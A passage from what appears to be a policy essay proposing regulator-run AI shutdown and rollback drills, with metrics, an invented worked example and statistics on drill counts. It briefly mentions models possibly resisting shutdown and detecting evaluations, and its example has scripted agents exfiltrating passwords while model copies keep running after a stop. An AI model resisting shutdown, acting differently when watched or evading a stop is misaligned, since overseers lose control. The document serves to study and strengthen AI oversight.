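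The rehearsal can also show how agents behave when they learn that a shutdown is coming. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires them never to resist correction or shutdown. But good behaviour in a rehearsal is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, since OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

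**A limited live rollback**, also yearly, would move real customers to the earlier version in steps of perhaps 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic. The time each step takes matters more than the final share. If the steps take 4, 6 and 25 minutes, the company is probably running out of spare chips, and a rollback for everyone could take hours. The examiner would need to ask where the chips for the remaining traffic would come from.

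A company also has to move all its customers when it retires a model. The examiner could time that switch with almost no extra work. Staff would have months to prepare, so it would be a weak test of their readiness, but it would show whether the earlier steps gave realistic results.

### When to stop the drill, and whom to warn

Before a live drill, the regulator and the company would write down the conditions for ending it, such as a set rate of failed requests, a problem with a critical customer's fallback, harmful answers from the older version, or the start of a real incident. A few named people on either side could end the drill on their own authority. The current version would stay loaded so that service could return within minutes.

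An aborted drill should count as neither a pass nor a failure. The examiner would record who stopped it and why, and repeat it within two months, so that a company doing badly could not abort to avoid failing. Staff also need a number to call to check whether an emergency is real, because someone who has been through several drills may assume the next alert is another one. The person answering would confirm only whether a live emergency was under way, without revealing the scenario.

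Hospitals, emergency services and utilities would stay out of the live rollback unless they volunteered. They would be told the three-week window in which it would happen, but not the hour. Their preparation needs testing too. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises companies that rely on AI tools to have a plan for a shutdown. A hospital could work without the model for an hour, while the developer's service ran normally, to find out which tasks its staff could no longer do by hand.

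Such practice may also speed up the decision to shut down. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the harm will be manageable. He is writing about cutting off power and networks, but a duty manager who has seen a hospital cope without the model may also hesitate less.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to define it | Where the evidence comes from |
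|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action to the first report by staff | The examiner's script and the company's messages |
| Time to decide | From that report to an order by someone with authority | An observer in the room |
| Time to stop | From the order to the last output anywhere on the list | Test accounts and records of chip use |
| Inference still running | Machines or accounts still active after the company announces a stop | The same sources, compared with the announcement |
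| Time to restore | From the order until the right version answers 99% of test requests | Test accounts |
| Safety of the restored version | Results on a fixed set of known attacks and dangerous requests | Tests run by the examiner |
| Records kept | Share of the agents' outside actions that staff can trace and classify | The examiner's script, compared with the company's list |

Mehta proposes similar measures for exercises on incidents such as theft by an insider or a compromised training system: time to triage, uptake of fixes, how long the compromise lasts, and the quality of disclosure. He pays more attention to how news of a problem reaches other companies. A regulator could add this to an exercise by asking when the developer would have warned its competitors and what it would have told them.

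The examiner would buy test accounts as any customer would, in several countries and from the developer, its cloud partners and resellers, and would replace them after each exercise. To tell which version is answering, the examiner could keep a private set of questions that the two versions reliably answer differently, and check the results against the developer's version labels.

To check for models that only employees use, the regulator needs a direct feed from the cloud partners and data centres showing which machines are busy. A busy machine could be running something else, though, and the label identifying its model normally comes from the developer, so an engineer on the examiner's side would have to inspect a sample of the machines.

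The regulator should publish both the company's times and the examiner's, regardless of which count towards the pass mark. Mehta likewise wants developers to report their own figure for one of his risk scores beside a standardised one, so that anyone can see the gap. He borrows the idea from bank regulation, where a bank that uses its own models must now count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of the standardised figure.

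A regulator could start by basing pass marks on promises that companies have already made. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its 30-minute rule for severe alerts to 31 members of Congress on September 2, 2026. Thirty minutes would be a reasonable first limit for a decision, subject to regular review. If software later takes over the decision, as OpenAI plans, the examiner would also have to count how often the software stops a healthy service.

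### A worked example

This example is invented, including the times. A developer is about to hold its yearly rehearsal on a copy of its system, part of which runs at a cloud partner. Its current model is version 8, and the previous one is version 7. The scenario drawn for the rehearsal involves agents that copy passwords. The regulator has chosen to run it on a Sunday night without telling the staff on duty. The time limits are 30 minutes each to detect, decide and stop, and 90 minutes to restore service.

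| Time | What happens | What the examiner records |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A scripted agent on version 8 copies the first of 50 passwords from simulated customers | The clock starts |
| 02:11 | Monitoring raises an alert, but the duty engineer is busy with a minor fault | Time of the alert |
| 02:19 | The engineer opens the alert and reports a possible incident | Time to detect: 19 minutes |
| 02:27 | Inject: a customer writes that it authorised a password check | Whether anyone verifies the message |
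| 02:41 | The duty manager finds that the check explains only one of six affected accounts, and orders a shutdown of version 8 and a rollback | Time to decide: 22 minutes |
| 02:46 | The public interface stops using version 8 | Confirmation from ordinary test accounts |
| 02:52 | The company announces that version 8 has stopped | The company's own time to stop: 11 minutes |
| 02:58 | A test account at the cloud partner still gets answers from version 8; the emergency number in the playbook is out of date | Inference still running |
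| 03:09 | The cloud partner cuts off version 8 | Last output to an outside account |
| 03:24 | Staff find and stop the extra copy that the examiner had hidden among the research tools | Time to stop: 43 minutes |
| 03:40 | Version 7 answers 99% of test requests | Time to restore: 59 minutes |
| 04:30 | Staff hand over a list of 46 copied passwords | Records kept: 92% |
| 05:00 | Inject: a sales manager asks to bring version 8 back, because engineers have blocked the server that received the passwords | What evidence staff require before a restart |

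The company passes every part of the exercise except the time to stop. It would have passed that part too if judged by its own log, because its dashboard counted only the public interface. Version 8 kept running for 32 minutes after the announcement, first at the cloud partner and then inside the company. The company needs a correct telephone number and a complete list of where its models run, since a faster shutdown command would have made little difference.

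The examiner also tries 100 known attacks on each version. Nine succeed against version 7 and four against version 8, so the rollback has reopened some old weaknesses. The company could switch off version 7's web browsing until it has a safer replacement. The company's records also missed four customers, so they would not have been warned that their passwords had been copied.

Staff should refuse the sales manager's request. They still don't know why the agents were copying passwords, and with only one server blocked, the agents could send the next batch somewhere else. Gruetzemacher argues that in much larger incidents, too, lifting containment before removing the threat only recreates the original danger.

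After a failure like this, the regulator might publish the result at once, order a repeat within 30 days and delay the company's next model release if it failed again. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers a way to connect the failure to other duties. Before releasing a model, developers would write a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable national security threat. They would then report within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and a government agency could require better safeguards. The proposal is meant for real incidents, but if a developer's argument relies on being able to stop its model within 30 minutes, a drill in which stopping it takes 43 minutes weakens the argument just as much.

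### How many clean drills are enough?

A company that passes one drill has shown that it can shut down its model, but not that it will succeed nearly every time. Suppose that each attempt fails with probability p. The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)^n

A company that fails 22% of drills on average would still pass 12 in a row about 5% of the time. Twelve clean drills therefore rule out only failure rates above about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

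| Clean drills in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

Running 59 drills would take almost five years at one a month, or a little over a year at one a week. Weekly drills are realistic if software runs most of each drill on a small share of traffic, but they would only show how often that one function fails. No developer could complete 59 full rehearsals before the system being tested went out of use.

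The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Twelve drills with the same team, fault and product are closer to one drill repeated. The count should restart after a major change to the traffic software. Failures are more informative. If one drill in 12 fails, failure rates up to about 34% remain plausible, and the engineers have a specific fault to repair.

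### Objections to live exercises

A drill might harm the people it is supposed to protect. Shutting down a live service with hundreds of millions of users would be hard to justify, so the programme uses a copy for the most disruptive work. This means that nobody ever tests the complete live system. A regulator could gradually raise the share of the live system it tests as fallbacks improve, but going straight to 100% to get a cleaner result would be a mistake.

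The developer would bear most of the cost, since it would have to set aside chips and engineers for the rehearsal. Mengesha explains that companies are unlikely to do enough of this on their own because they would bear the expense, while the benefit of a well-handled crisis would be spread across everyone else. But a small company could struggle to run a full copy of its system. Mehta would scale requirements to a company's capabilities and reach, and a regulator could likewise ask smaller developers only for the monthly drills.

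Leaks are likely at some point because a few engineers have to help prepare each exercise. The hour and other details can still surprise staff if someone reveals the scenario type. A leak of the company's list of systems or its emergency procedures would be more serious because an attacker could use either. The regulator should therefore receive data without being able to send commands, and keep the list on the company's premises where possible.

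Companies may also put their best people on duty when they expect a visit. Staff lists and chip records from earlier dates would reveal this. If a company responds by having good people on duty every night, the exercise has worked.

To discourage companies from aiming for the bare minimum, a regulator could publish each company's actual times. A company that took 29 minutes would then look worse than one that took 12, even though both had passed. This would work better than hiding the pass marks, which some regulators might want to do.

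Regulators may lack the skills to run such an exercise. Mehta says the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already employ machine learning experts. But he adds that the American centre has no power to enforce incident reporting and now concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Much of the work in an exercise is closer to managing large computer systems than to AI research, so a regulator could also recruit people who have handled outages at cloud companies.

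Hiring private specialists would be quicker but would bring conflicts of interest. Gekker and colleagues disclosed that Irregular, a security company that employs three of them, sells audits and testing to AI developers and could profit from their recommendations. A specialist who has recently worked for a developer shouldn't time its shutdown exercise. The regulator could start with a few small drills at volunteer companies while it trains its own staff, and delay full rehearsals until its examiners can check that a model has stopped without relying on a dashboard.
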